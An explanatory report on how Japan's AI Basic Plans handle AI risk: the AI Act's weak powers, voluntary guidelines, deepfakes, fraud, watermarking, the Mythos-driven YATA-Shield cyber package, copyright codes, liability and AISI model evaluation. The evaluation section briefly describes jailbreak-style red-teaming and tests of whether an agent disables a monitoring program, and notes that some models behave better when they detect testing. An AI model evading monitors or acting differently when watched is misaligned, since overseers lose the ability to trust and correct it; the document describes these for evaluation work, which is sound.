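# How Japan's AI Basic Plan deals with safety, reliability and risk

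## What is the AI Basic Plan, and what can it require of anyone?

Japan's AI Basic Plan is the national government's strategy for artificial intelligence. It lists what ministries are to do to spread the use of AI, build up its development in Japan and deal with the harm it may cause. The Cabinet adopted the first Plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026 with the second, which is now in force. Both versions give instructions to ministries but do not bind companies, which affects much of what the government can do about risk.

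### The law behind the Plan

The Plan exists because a statute requires one. In May 2025 parliament passed Act No. 53 of 2025, a law to promote the research, development and use of AI. It is usually called the AI Act, but is unrelated to the European Union's law of that name. According to *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, the Cabinet Office's Japanese-language page on the law, the Act took partial effect on 4 June 2025 and full effect on 1 September. The page gives two points of background, which also appear in the Plan: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its citizens were uneasy about the risks.

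The Act is mainly about promoting AI, as its full title suggests. In the official English version, published by Japanese Law Translation as *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), Article 1 states that the purpose is to promote AI research, development and use for the benefit of citizens' lives and the national economy. The Act first mentions harm in the fourth paragraph of Article 3, which states that AI could assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright if used by the wrong people or by improper methods, and calls for transparency and other necessary measures.

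Article 18 requires the government to have a basic plan. The plan must contain the basic policy on promoting AI, the measures for promoting it, and whatever else the government needs to carry those measures forward. This list does not include a chapter on risk, but the plan covers risk because it must also follow the principles of Article 3 and build on the Act's "basic measures", two of which concern misuse.

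The AI Strategic Headquarters drafts the Plan. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the Minister for Artificial Intelligence Strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The Prime Minister then takes the draft to the Cabinet, which consists of the same people. Approval at that level is largely ceremonial. According to the Headquarters' minutes of 19 December 2025, *人工知能戦略本部（第３回）議事概要* (2025), the ministers approved the draft of the first Plan and a set of national guidelines in a ten-minute meeting. Outside experts and the secretariat had done the work beforehand.

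### Two Plans in under seven months

Under both versions, the government reviews the Plan as needed, and in principle every year. Japan's Cabinet Office, in its *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026), promises annual updates "for the foreseeable future". The second Plan came well under a year after the first.

The Cabinet attributes the revision to the speed of the technology. The opening chapter of *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which Japan's Cabinet Office published in English, describes a situation that had "once again changed significantly" within six months, chiefly through the spread of agentic AI. These systems plan a task, carry it out, check the result and revise it with little human direction. News coverage pointed to a more specific concern. When the government released the draft on 19 June, Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation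 on AI Risks* (2026) reported that officials had in mind models such as Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and the cyberattacks such models might make possible. After the Cabinet's decision in July, Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) again presented the launch of Mythos as background to the revision.

This is true but incomplete, because a revision was already coming. *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a discussion paper on the revision from Japan's Cabinet Office, quotes an instruction that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave on 19 December 2025, four days before the Cabinet adopted the first Plan. Takaichi told the responsible minister to add a public-private investment roadmap to the Plan by the following summer, covering investment targets, institutional reform, training and data. Working groups began meeting on 2 February, and on 18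 February one of them discussed strengthening AISI, the government-affiliated institute that evaluates AI models. The timetable therefore came from investment policy, but the new models seem to have changed how much of the second Plan deals with danger.

### Who has to obey it

The Plan gives ministries a list of assignments. Each initiative ends with the names of the ministries responsible, and a double circle marks the one that coordinates the rest. The Headquarters follows up on progress against benchmarks, which it has not yet set. It may request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It may also "ask for necessary cooperation" from anyone else, but only if it finds this particularly necessary.

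Under Article 7 of the AI Act, anyone who develops or provides AI products, or uses AI in business, "must cooperate" with the government's measures, while universities and citizens need only "endeavor" to cooperate. A company that refuses breaches this duty but faces no penalty under the Act, which also gives the government no power to issue orders, inspect premises or demand records. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), reports that the state's authority under the law is seen as weak and that a draft bill outlined in November 2026 is meant to strengthen it.

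The Plan can still affect companies indirectly, when a ministry turns one of its items into separate legislation. Personal data is the clearest case so far. In the first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), also from Japan's Cabinet Office, the Cabinet told the Personal Information Protection Commission to examine the consent rules that stood in the way of AI development, and to aim for an early bill. By July 2026 the bill was law. It lets firms pass personal data to third parties without the person's consent where the only use is AI development or similar work that counts as compiling statistics, and it penalises breaches of the conditions attached. Those penalties bind companies, but they come from the amending law, not the Plan, and were introduced to accompany the looser consent rules.

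The government can also influence AI suppliers through its purchasing, because those that want public contracts have a reason to comply that others lack. The Cabinet expects careful government procurement to help make the AI in wider use trustworthy and transparent. According to the second Plan, 180,000 government employees have access to GENAI, the state's own generative AI service.

### The two tools on risk: guidelines and inquiries

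Article 13 of the AI Act requires the government to issue guidelines for the appropriate development and use of AI, in line with international norms. The Headquarters adopted these guidelines on 19 December 2025, and they are entirely voluntary. In the government's separate AI guidelines for business, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains the preference for such "soft law" by saying that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation.

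In the *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), Japan's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters declines to give a single definition or standard of what is appropriate. It lists ten elements for everyone to consider:

- human-centricity, fairness and safety
- transparency, accountability and security
- privacy, fair competition and AI literacy
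- innovation

The last of these is slightly odd for a document about restraint. The parties are to address "factors that hinder the utilization of AI", which amounts to an instruction to use more AI.

The Headquarters makes its most detailed requests of developers and providers. It asks them to run a risk management system throughout a product's life, with senior management involved, and to assess how criminals might use the product for fraud or cyberattacks. They should work to suppress false or biased outputs, tell users about the product's limits and forbidden uses, and have a plan for keeping services going when something fails. The Headquarters calls it "desirable" to answer requests for disclosure about training data as far as possible. Even where the data is a trade secret, the developer should first consider the request sincerely. The Headquarters also considers testing by independent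 outsiders desirable.

Each ministry must appoint an officer responsible for AI governance and keep the reasons for AI-assisted decisions as clear as it can. Citizens, whom the guidelines treat as the main users of AI, are to obey the law, check the source and accuracy of AI output, keep decisions under human judgement, and refrain from slander and disinformation.

To encourage firms, the Headquarters suggests that being open about these efforts should raise their corporate value and give them a competitive advantage. That may well be right for a company selling to cautious Japanese customers. The guidelines also expressly cover overseas businesses, but it is hard to see how this incentive would influence a developer with no reputation in Japan to protect.

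The international norms behind Article 13 come mainly from the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 countries launched it in May 2023 to discuss international rules for AI (Jiji Press, *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*, 2026). By December 2025, the process had a supporting group of 60 countries and regions, and 24 organisations had filed reports under its voluntary reporting scheme.

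The other tool is Article 16, which directs the state to follow trends in AI at home and abroad, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and work out countermeasures. Based on the results, officials give guidance, advice or information to developers, businesses and others, "or take other necessary measures". The Act gives them no coercive power to use under that open-ended phrase. The government can use an Article 16 inquiry to establish publicly that something has gone wrong and to tell a company what it expects. This can put considerable pressure on a large firm with a reputation to protect, but an anonymous operator abroad can ignore it.

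### Where risk sits in the Plan

The Plan has four pillars, each with an English slogan. "Adopt AI" is about getting government, businesses and the public to use AI. "Create AI" is about developing models, chips, data centres and data in Japan. "Enhance AI Trustworthiness" is the governance pillar, covering rules, evaluation, security and international cooperation. "Collaborate with AI" deals with jobs, education and the division of labour between people and machines.

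The Cabinet put most of the material on risk in the third pillar, which covers the Article 16 inquiries, the guidelines, the measures against crime and cyberattacks, and the work of AISI. The pillar's list of domestic measures grew from six in the first Plan to ten in the second. The fourth pillar covers intellectual property, liability for damage and the effects on employment, and the first pillar has a few lines on leaks of trade secrets.

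The principle of "promoting innovation while mitigating risks" is meant to unite the pillars in both versions. The Cabinet presents these aims as compatible and relies on frequent revision to balance them. In the first Plan, it also argues that mitigating risks will promote innovation, because people who trust AI will try it, their use will produce experience and data, and the data will help Japanese developers build better systems. The Plan's central slogan, "Trustworthy AI", means AI that is transparent, fair and safe enough for people to use with confidence. The slogan also reflects a commercial strategy, since the Cabinet concedes that Japan fell behind in the scale of investment and hopes to compete on trustworthiness. Neither Plan includes a test that a model must pass to qualify as "Trustworthy AI".

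The first Plan sorts risks into three classes. The technical risks are misjudgements, hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) and inappropriate outputs. The Cabinet's list of social risks includes discrimination and bias, criminal use, excessive dependence, infringements of privacy and intellectual property, environmental burdens, and the spread of false information. Cyberattacks are the only example given of a national security risk.

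The Basic Plan's reason for acting on these risks is that they "understandably cause public anxiety". To build momentum for trying AI out, the government must dispel that anxiety by identifying risks promptly and ensuring transparency, fairness and safety. This plausibly explains why Japanese people hesitate to use AI, but it is a rather weak reason for reducing risk, because a serious hazard that few people have heard of does nothing to slow adoption. Article 3 of the AI Act gives a stronger reason for precaution, which is the harm to citizens' rights and interests.

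### What agentic AI added

In the second Plan, the Cabinet replaces the language about anxiety with a statement that the risks themselves are becoming "increasingly complex and serious". It attributes much of this change to agentic AI.

The second Plan keeps the three classes of risk and adds new examples to each. The new technical risk is large-scale failure through chains of malfunctions. The Cabinet does not explain the mechanism, but presumably the worry is that when one agent acts on another's output, an early error can pass through several systems before a person looks at it. Among social risks, the Cabinet now includes the blurring of responsibility. If an agent has planned and executed a task by itself, it may be unclear whether the developer, the business deploying it or the person who set the goal should be held responsible for the damage. The Cabinet also adds effects on employment.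 The first Plan did not include these in its classes of risk and dealt with them under the fourth pillar, through surveys and measures such as education and reskilling. Excessive dependence was already listed, but the second Plan covers it in more detail, with concerns about human relationships and about reliance that leads to "shallow thinking".

The second Plan's national security example is much more specific than the first Plan's, which was the single word "cyberattacks". The new example describes an agent that finds weaknesses in a system by itself, constructs an attack, carries it out and revises it while it is under way.

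The Cabinet calls its approach "responsible agile governance". The agile part, carried over from the first Plan, is a repeating cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, based on the view that rules for a fast-moving technology will need frequent revision. The second Plan combines this cycle with three kinds of response. Institutional responses are laws and guidelines, and the Cabinet commits to reviewing the AI Act and making Article 16 inquiries more agile. Technical responses build controls into the design of models and test models against standards. Organisational responses are arrangements inside a company or agency, such as training staff, tracking incidents and assigning responsibilities.

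The Cabinet accepts that government systems alone will not be enough. Of the three kinds of response, the state fully controls only the institutional one. Technical controls depend on developers, the most advanced of which are foreign, and organisational measures depend on the managers of each business that deploys an agent.

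## What does the Plan do about deepfakes, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and intellectual property?

For most of these harms, the Cabinet relies on existing criminal and civil law to punish offenders and compensate victims. The Plan mostly adds studies, advice, guidelines and support for new technology. Cyberattacks are the exception, because the government has its own systems to defend and began defending them before the second Plan was finished.

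### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Under the first Plan, Japan's Cabinet Office was to study them through Article 16 inquiries. The corresponding item in the second Plan no longer mentions deepfakes. The Cabinet Office still leads the inquiries and is to run them in "a more agile manner", but the Cabinet does not explain what that would involve.

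Asked about AI-generated child pornography in May 2025, while the AI Act was still a bill, the minister Minoru Kiuchi told parliament that these inquiries and guidance would cover cases that existing law could not easily reach. In other cases, the authorities would use the Penal Code and the laws against child pornography and revenge pornography, according to *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか* on 国会まるごとナビ, a website that summarises parliamentary debates.

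Officials started the first two inquiries before the AI Strategic Headquarters was in place, and Japan's Cabinet Office reported the results in September 2025. For the inquiry into sexual deepfakes, officials checked about 50 web apps said to produce them and found that only a few still could. The others had broken cloud companies' terms of service, and the companies had cut them off or warned them to disable the function. The apps that still worked easily produced images that looked like real photographs.

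Programs that people download and run on their own computers were a harder problem, because no cloud company can switch them off. Officials found at least 10,000 that could make images or videos, and confirmed that some could produce sexual deepfakes. Installing them takes some skill, but guides were circulating that made it easy even for secondary school pupils. A non-profit group that supports victims told officials that the targets were shifting from celebrities to ordinary people. Reports had risen in March and April, presumably because people were misusing photographs from graduation albums. Most of the images circulate in closed online groups, and officials conceded that they probably could not see the full extent of the problem.

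They concluded that they should keep monitoring the problem and consider measures with other ministries. This is a weak response to the finding that schoolchildren can easily make such images. The inquiry showed that cloud companies can shut down web apps, but the companies had done so under their own terms of service. The published results contain no guidance for people who distribute the downloadable programs.

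The other inquiry concerned AI in recruitment and staff appraisal. Officials interviewed several leading developers and several companies that use such systems. They found no major problem, but noted that fairness might not get enough attention in some of the newer AI interview systems. Interviewing established developers is not a very demanding test, because it leaves out the firms that officials were most worried about.

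In January 2026 the Japanese government responded to users of Grok, Elon Musk's AI service, creating sexualised images of people without their consent and spreading them on the social network X. Officials sent X written questions about how it prevents violations of privacy and likeness, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). The government also threatened "all possible measures" against the company, according to Kwaak's *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (2026). Under the AI Act, at least, those measures amounted to guidance and publicity. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had meanwhile restricted access to Grok.

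The police have stronger powers against individuals. In August 2026, Tokyo police arrested an office worker for allegedly using generative AI to turn ordinary photographs, some of junior high school girls, into obscene images and sharing them on social media, according to News On Japan's *Man Arrested for Allegedly Posting AI-Generated Obscene Images*.

### Fraud and other crime

The National Police Agency leads on crime under both Plans. Under the first, it was to respond to cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes that exploit AI, and to improve its handling of AI-related cyber incidents. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications was to help. In the second Plan, the Cabinet added terrorism, including attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons, and brought in the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates policy for the Prime Minister.

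Fraud gets very little attention for such a common crime. The word appears once in the second Plan, in a list, and the Cabinet gives no specific task to banks or telephone companies, which could stop a suspicious transfer or call. Under both Plans, the police are to use more AI in their own work, but the Cabinet does not link this to fraud. Under the voluntary guidelines of December 2025, developers should consider how criminals might misuse their products, but a fraudster can choose a tool whose developer ignored the guidelines.

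### Disinformation

The measure on disinformation hardly changed between the two Plans. It supports the development of technology for identifying AI-generated content and controlling AI systems. The Cabinet's examples of identification technology are digital watermarks and tools for checking authenticity afterwards. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications leads the measure, with the education and industry ministries.

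A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system adds to content as it generates it. It may consist of tiny changes to the pixels of an image or a slight statistical preference for certain words in a text. A detector built for the pattern can find it, but only if the system added the mark, and someone running an openly available model on their own computer can often turn watermarking off. Cropping or heavy compression can damage the signal in an image, and rewording can remove it from text. Finding a watermark is therefore fairly good evidence that AI made the content, but content without a detectable one may still be AI-generated.

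Later checks examine the finished file. Some tools look for traces that AI systems tend to leave, such as odd lighting in a picture or unnatural frequencies in a voice. These tools often do worse on output from newer systems, and they sometimes flag genuine material. Other tools check a digital signature that a camera or publisher attached when creating the file. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. But a screenshot doesn't keep the signature, and some platforms remove it. A genuine signed photograph with a false caption would also pass the signature check.

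The ministry was already working on technology to counter AI-generated false information online before the Plan existed. In March 2025 it received Boston Consulting Group's report on developing and testing this technology, *生成AIに起因するインターネット上の偽・誤情報等への対策技術に係る調査の請負* (2025).

Parliament has gone further than the Plan on elections. A new law requires clear labels on AI-generated images and videos shared on social media during campaigns, according to The News International's *Japan enacts new election law mandating AI labels on social media* (2026). The duty begins in March 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Jepun wajibkan kandungan AI dalam kempen pilihan raya dilabel mulai Mac* (2026). Honest campaigners will presumably comply, but when someone posts a fake without a label, the authorities must first establish that AI made it, which requires the same imperfect detection tools.

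### Cyberattacks and Project YATA-Shield

The first Plan covered cyberattacks in the same item as fraud, and the Cabinet otherwise promised only "appropriate measures" and more use of AI for security. The second Plan's largest addition is about cyberattacks. Japan's Cabinet Office lists two new items led by the Cabinet Secretariat, and the longer one involves eleven other ministries and agencies.

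The immediate cause was Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The company announced a preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model was too good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that can let an attacker in) for general release, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research's *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる* (坂本, 2026). Selected organisations received access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos can find and exploit thousands of previously unknown flaws with little further human guidance.

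Japan's government responded to Mythos within about six weeks. On 14 May, Prime Minister Takaichi called finding vulnerabilities "a race against time", as Jiji Press reported in *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026). The Financial Services Agency launched its own work on the threat the same day, according to MLex's *Japan moves to address cybersecurity threats from Mythos, frontier AI*. By 19 May, the first interagency meeting on AI-related cyber risks had adopted Project YATA-Shield, a package that Sakamaki (2026) describes in *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* as a response to Mythos and other frontier models.

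YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI". It also alludes to the Yata no Kagami, the sacred mirror in Japan's imperial regalia, since a mirror reflects things accurately. The package has nine measures, according to 厚生労働省's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, a set of slides from the health ministry. Five of them concern finding and fixing flaws:

- closer work with foreign governments and large technology companies
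- alerts to software vendors
- technical support from AISI
- development of new technology
- use of high-performance AI to strengthen cyber defence

The other four measures are for the organisations that attackers might target. The government is to issue alerts to operators of critical infrastructure, take early action in finance that other sectors can follow, support training, and protect its own systems.

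Defenders can try to find flaws before attackers do by searching with the same kind of model an attacker might use. A frontier model examines a system, specialists check what it reports, and whoever maintains the software fixes the flaws. Under the second Plan, the government is to inspect critical systems across all ministries in this way. This requires access to suitable models, and on 3 June the digital minister announced that the government had obtained access to Mythos Preview.

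Outside government, the package relies largely on alerts, which do not themselves oblige anyone to act. The government urges software vendors to use frontier AI to find and fix flaws in their products early. It advises infrastructure operators to install fixes promptly, starting where the risk is greatest, to maintain several layers of defence and to prepare for an incident. Finding flaws faster helps only if people also fix them faster, which is difficult for a hospital or power company that cannot easily take its equipment offline.

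Most of this advice would have been sensible before Mythos. 坂本 argues that companies need to change their thinking and move faster, but that the essential defences are the same. 坂本 also concedes that no measure yet removes the concern. The case for YATA-Shield therefore depends mostly on the need to act faster. The second Plan reinforces this by calling on executives to lead the work instead of leaving it to technical staff.

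The strategy also depends on American companies. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, and OpenAI gave only certain verified users access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Under the AI Act, Japan cannot compel either company to share a model. But the draft bill outlined in November would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*.

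### Intellectual property and training data

On intellectual property, both Plans task the Cabinet Office with ensuring transparency, encouraging payment to content holders, developing an advice service on infringement by generative AI and publishing easy-to-understand information.

Transparency matters because copyright owners often cannot tell whether a developer has trained a model on their work. Japanese copyright law allows much of this training without permission, but not where it would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Owners who do not know what a model was trained on will find it hard to argue that this exception applies.

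The main result so far is a voluntary code for generative AI businesses, which the government's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters published on 25 August 2026, according to 国立国会図書館's *知的財産戦略本部、生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コードを公表* (2026). The official English version, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, bases the code on the "spirit" of the AI Act and on the stewardship codes used in corporate governance. The code borrows the "comply or explain" approach of those stewardship codes, so a company that accepts it either follows each principle or explains why it does not.

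The Communist Party's newspaper summarised the three principles a few days before publication (Shimbun Akahata, *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き*, 2026). Under the first, companies publish an outline of their training methods and data, including the programs that collect material from the internet, and should avoid collecting from pirate sites. Under the second, companies tell rights holders whether the training data includes their work, if the rights holders are taking legal action or supply a link to a page containing the work. Under the third, users can find out where an AI output came from in certain circumstances. None of the principles compels companies to disclose sensitive information, and Akahata called the result toothless.

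Opinion on the code had been divided since the first draft. Japan's Cabinet Office reported that the government received 2,161 comments in a consultation that ended in January 2026. Some respondents wanted the code to be compulsory, and others wanted the government to start on legislation if enough companies ignored it. By contrast, *「生成 AI の適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（修文案）」に関する意見* (2026), from the software industry group BSA, welcomed the statement that the code is not legally binding and does not force companies to reveal trade secrets.

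On 14 August, 吳 (2026) reported in *日本擬定跨部會AI安全政策 欲引領全球治理方向* that the government was considering making developers disclose their training data. Four days later, an official presenting the revised draft described it as soft law, according to the minutes in 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026). The published code does not make disclosure compulsory.

Companies could file their responses from 26 October, and five did so on the first day, including Google, the Japanese developer SB Intuitions and ABEJA. Google and ABEJA said they would not answer rights holders' questions about individual web addresses (春夏冬, 2026, *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*). Government staff do not review the filings.

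This shows the weakness of "comply or explain". An individual artist's most useful question is probably about a specific web page, yet a company can refuse to answer it and still take part in the code. The refusal is at least public, and some respondents to the consultation hoped businesses would compare these disclosures when choosing an AI supplier.

Neither Plan sets a payment rate, creates a fund for payments or names a body to collect them. Rights in AI output are also unresolved. The Cabinet Office is to "examine the appropriate state" of intellectual property rights in products and services made with AI, a task it also had under the first Plan.

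### Unauthorised use of voices

The second Plan, unlike the first, addresses the use of people's voices without permission. A group led by the Cabinet Office, which includes the police, the justice ministry and the patent office, is to develop guidelines on how tort law, which covers civil claims for wrongful harm, applies to such use. The guidelines will cover publicity rights, which protect the commercial value of a well-known person's identity, and other personality rights.

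The group will also consider whether new legislation is needed, possibly an amendment to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. That law lets businesses take action against competitors' unfair practices, such as imitating a well-known brand. An amendment might help a voice actor whose imitators sell recordings in the same market, but it would do less for an ordinary person whose voice has no commercial value.

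The scale of copying explains the interest in performers. According to Japan Today's *43,000 non-consensual AI celebrity deepfakes created in 2 months*, a non-profit rights organisation found more than 43,000 images and videos that it suspected of using AI to copy the likenesses or voices of Japanese celebrities and voice actors without consent. They came from about two months beginning in June 2025.

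### Young users, advice and liability

The second Plan adds an item on young people, led by the Children and Families Agency. It commits the government to "take necessary measures as appropriate" so that young people can use AI safely, but does not specify the measures.

Another new item is support for people harmed by AI. The Cabinet Office, with the Consumer Affairs Agency, is to expand public advice services and help companies set up complaint procedures. Both measures depend on people realising that something has gone wrong. A Consumer Commission panel considered cases in which people may not notice, such as an AI assistant gradually influencing what someone buys. In a draft outline of 26 November 2026, the panel's secretariat argued that such effects accumulate and are hard to notice or to remedy afterwards, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIが消費者の判断に与える影響、事前の対策を 消費者委の専門調査会が報告書骨子案* (2026). It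 therefore called for protection that does not depend on consumers recognising the harm, while noting that research has not yet settled how large the risk is.

Work on civil liability for AI began before the first Plan. デジタル庁's *我が国及び諸外国における生成AIに係る動向* (2025), a Digital Agency document from that September, mentions a study group on the subject. The industry ministry led the work under the first Plan, and the Cabinet Office took over under the second, which specifically includes agentic AI.

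On 24 November 2026 a government expert panel held its first meeting on who is responsible for an AI system's actions and what work AI may do in licensed professions. 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か 政府の専門調査会が初会合、資格業務の線引きも論点* (2026) describes the officials' example of a shopping assistant that is told to buy earphones for no more than ¥20,000 but orders a pair for ¥50,000. If a human agent exceeds their authority, the customer may still be bound by the contract under the Civil Code if the seller had good reason to believe the agent was authorised. An AI system cannot hold legal rights or duties, so it is unclear how far this rule applies. The officials listed duties for the developer, the service provider and the customer, but did not decide who should pay.

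They did start from the principle that a human must bear final responsibility, and they want to avoid a "responsibility gap" in which nobody does. The panel will also consider activity logs, insurance and product liability. Its work on responsibility will continue in 2027 and contribute to reforms expected around June, alongside the next version of the Plan.

### Example: a cloned voice in a phone fraud

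Suppose a fraudster copies a man's voice from videos he has posted online, phones his mother and persuades her to transfer ¥2 million. This is fraud under the Penal Code, whether or not the caller used AI. The police investigate, and under the second Plan the National Police Agency is to improve their ability to deal with such cases. The Plan gives the mother no right to compensation.

The Cabinet Office could open an Article 16 inquiry into the voice-cloning service and advise its provider to add safeguards. This might protect later victims if the provider follows the advice. The technology the communications ministry supports would probably not have helped during the call. The fraudster could have chosen a tool that adds no watermark, and someone who thinks she is talking to her distressed son is unlikely to stop and run a detector.

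The son has a separate complaint about the use of his voice. The planned guidelines may clarify whether he can claim damages for a violation of his personality rights. He would still need to identify the person who copied his voice. Publicity rights are unlikely to help him unless he is famous.

His mother could go to one of the expanded advice services. She might also sue the provider of the cloning tool, but the government is still examining how to divide responsibility in such cases, and she could struggle to prove that a fault in the service caused her loss. Her best chance of recovering money is a 2007 law, unrelated to AI, that allows banks to freeze accounts used for fraud and distribute what remains among the victims. She would need to contact the bank before the fraudster empties the account.

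## How are AI models to be evaluated, and does the Plan reckon with catastrophic risk?

Much of what the Plan offers against misuse takes effect after someone has done harm. Testing a model can reveal a danger earlier, and the government has given that job to AISI. The second Plan expands AISI's work considerably, but developers do not have to submit their models for testing, and a bad result would not stop a release. The second Plan also names some ways people might use AI to cause a catastrophe, but it does not consider whether AI systems might escape human control.

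### What it means to evaluate a model

Evaluating a model means systematically testing what it can do and how it behaves. To measure capability, evaluators might build a copy of a company's network with known weaknesses, tell the model to break in and record how far it gets. To test safeguards, red teams play the part of attackers. They rephrase forbidden requests, hide them in fiction or split them into harmless-looking pieces, and see whether the model eventually helps. Evaluators can also check what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. They might give an agent a job in a simulated office that it could finish sooner by switching off a monitoring program, and see whether it does.

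It is harder to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a nerve agent. They use substitutes, such as questions about the difficult steps or a harmless laboratory task that takes similar skills. They may give the task to beginners, some with the model and some with only a search engine. If those with the model do much better, the model would probably help an attacker too.

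Alarming results are easier to interpret than reassuring ones. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whereas one that fails may just have had poor instructions or too few tools, and a more skilful user might succeed with it later. Some models also detect signs that they are being tested and behave better than they would elsewhere. An institute therefore needs skilled staff, computing power and close access to the model, and it has to repeat its tests when the model or its tools change.

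Japan set up AISI in February 2024. Its early publications included guides to safety evaluation and red teaming, which explain how developers and providers can test their own systems.

### The promise to double AISI's staff

In the first Plan, the Cabinet promised to "immediately expand staffing to approximately twice the current level" at Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), in the Cabinet Office's translation. Its benchmark was the UK AI Security Institute, which had about 200 people as of September 2025 and an initial budget of about £100 million (¥20 billion). Doubling would match the British headcount only if AISI already had about 100 people. The Cabinet didn't give AISI's current headcount or set a budget.

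The second Plan contains neither the target nor the benchmark, so it no longer gives a number that anyone could hold the government to. The Cabinet states that it has strengthened AISI's functions, and it promises to hire more technical experts and build up evaluation facilities. But it gives no headcount or budget, so it is unclear whether the staff doubled. The government may have dropped the target because it was met, or because recruitment was going badly.

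Hiring evaluators is likely to be difficult, since AI companies often want to employ the same people who can test a frontier model. The Cabinet promises better employment conditions and living environments to attract AI researchers and developers, but makes no similar offer to evaluators.

### Testing before release

In December 2025, the month the Cabinet adopted the first Plan, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed that developers commission AISI to test frontier models before release. If testing finds a problem at that stage, the developer can still delay the model or improve its safeguards. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can keep a copy, so the company cannot recall the model.

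Commissioning would also help with access. AISI can test a public model much as any customer can, and it can download an open-weight one. For an unreleased model it needs the developer's help, and it may need a version without the usual safeguards to find out what the model can do. But the developer would be AISI's client, and might try to limit what AISI tests or keep the results private.

The Cabinet did not adopt the idea in either Plan. In the first, it called for a system to evaluate models' safety, "broader appropriateness" and security, but did not say when the tests should happen. It came closer in the second, with the "proactive evaluation" of frontier AI, but did not explain whether "proactive" means before release. AISI could satisfy this wording by testing a model months after its public release.

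The party's proposal would have been more useful for the most dangerous models, but it would still have depended on foreign developers, who build most of them and have less reason than Japanese firms to bring their work to AISI. The British institute has tested several leading models before release under voluntary arrangements, so Japan might not need to compel developers to take part. It would need to offer them something they value, such as expertise in Japanese or access to government specialists.

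### What the second Plan adds to AISI's work

AISI's most important new task is to evaluate frontier AI to help deter events that threaten national security. The Cabinet does not list these events. Under the item on Project YATA-Shield, the cybersecurity package, AISI is also to collect information on the cybersecurity performance of AI models and evaluate it. Cyber capability is the only dangerous capability that the Cabinet explicitly tells AISI to test. The broader wording on national security would also cover testing whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons, but the Plan does not require AISI to do this.

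AISI is also to work on guidelines for the safety and security of AI, including agentic AI, and to collect and share international reports of incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident is something that went wrong, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, while a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, such as a phrase that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. If AISI receives reports from abroad, it can warn Japanese users before the same thing happens to them. However, the Cabinet does not require companies to file reports, and a company has a reason to keep quiet about a failure that only its staff have noticed.

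The Cabinet also wants AISI at the centre of a technical capability that covers traceability, guardrails and "information sharing in times of crisis". Traceability presumably means the ability to reconstruct what a system did and why, which would help investigators after an agent had caused damage. The Plan does not define a crisis, set a deadline for passing on information or list whom AISI should call. These details matter in an emergency because a bank and a hospital using the same faulty model need to hear about the fault within hours, perhaps before the developer has agreed on a public statement.

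Under the last addition, ministries are to set up ways to use AISI's test results in their regulations, guidelines and daily work. The AI Strategic Headquarters is to gather evaluation findings and news of technical trends and incidents, and encourage ministries to review and revise their rules "voluntarily".

If AISI found that a popular model could take over a water plant's control system, the finding would go to the Headquarters, and the ministries responsible for water and cybersecurity could warn operators or tighten their guidance. This improves on the first Plan, under which the government was to evaluate models and "take necessary measures" but had no channel for passing findings to ministries. However, the developer could still keep selling the model unchanged.

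### What the Plan leaves out

Neither Plan requires developers to submit models to AISI, before or after release, and the AI Act sets no penalty for breaching its general duty to cooperate.

The Plans also set no threshold at which an evaluation result would stop a release or require stronger safeguards. One such threshold might be that a model enables beginners to carry out most steps in making a pathogen. Without a threshold, officials have to decide what is too dangerous after they have seen the result, when the developer may already have announced a launch date. The Cabinet also does not require AI to pass an evaluation before it can be sold to the government, although it wants public procurement to make AI more trustworthy throughout the country.

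Evaluation methods are still immature, and a badly chosen test could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. A ban in Japan alone would also do little about a model that people could use from servers abroad. These are fairly good reasons not to write a fixed numerical threshold into a plan that the Cabinet revises every year, but weaker reasons for having no procedure at all. The Cabinet could still have specified who decides, on what evidence and how quickly.

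### Testbeds for reliability

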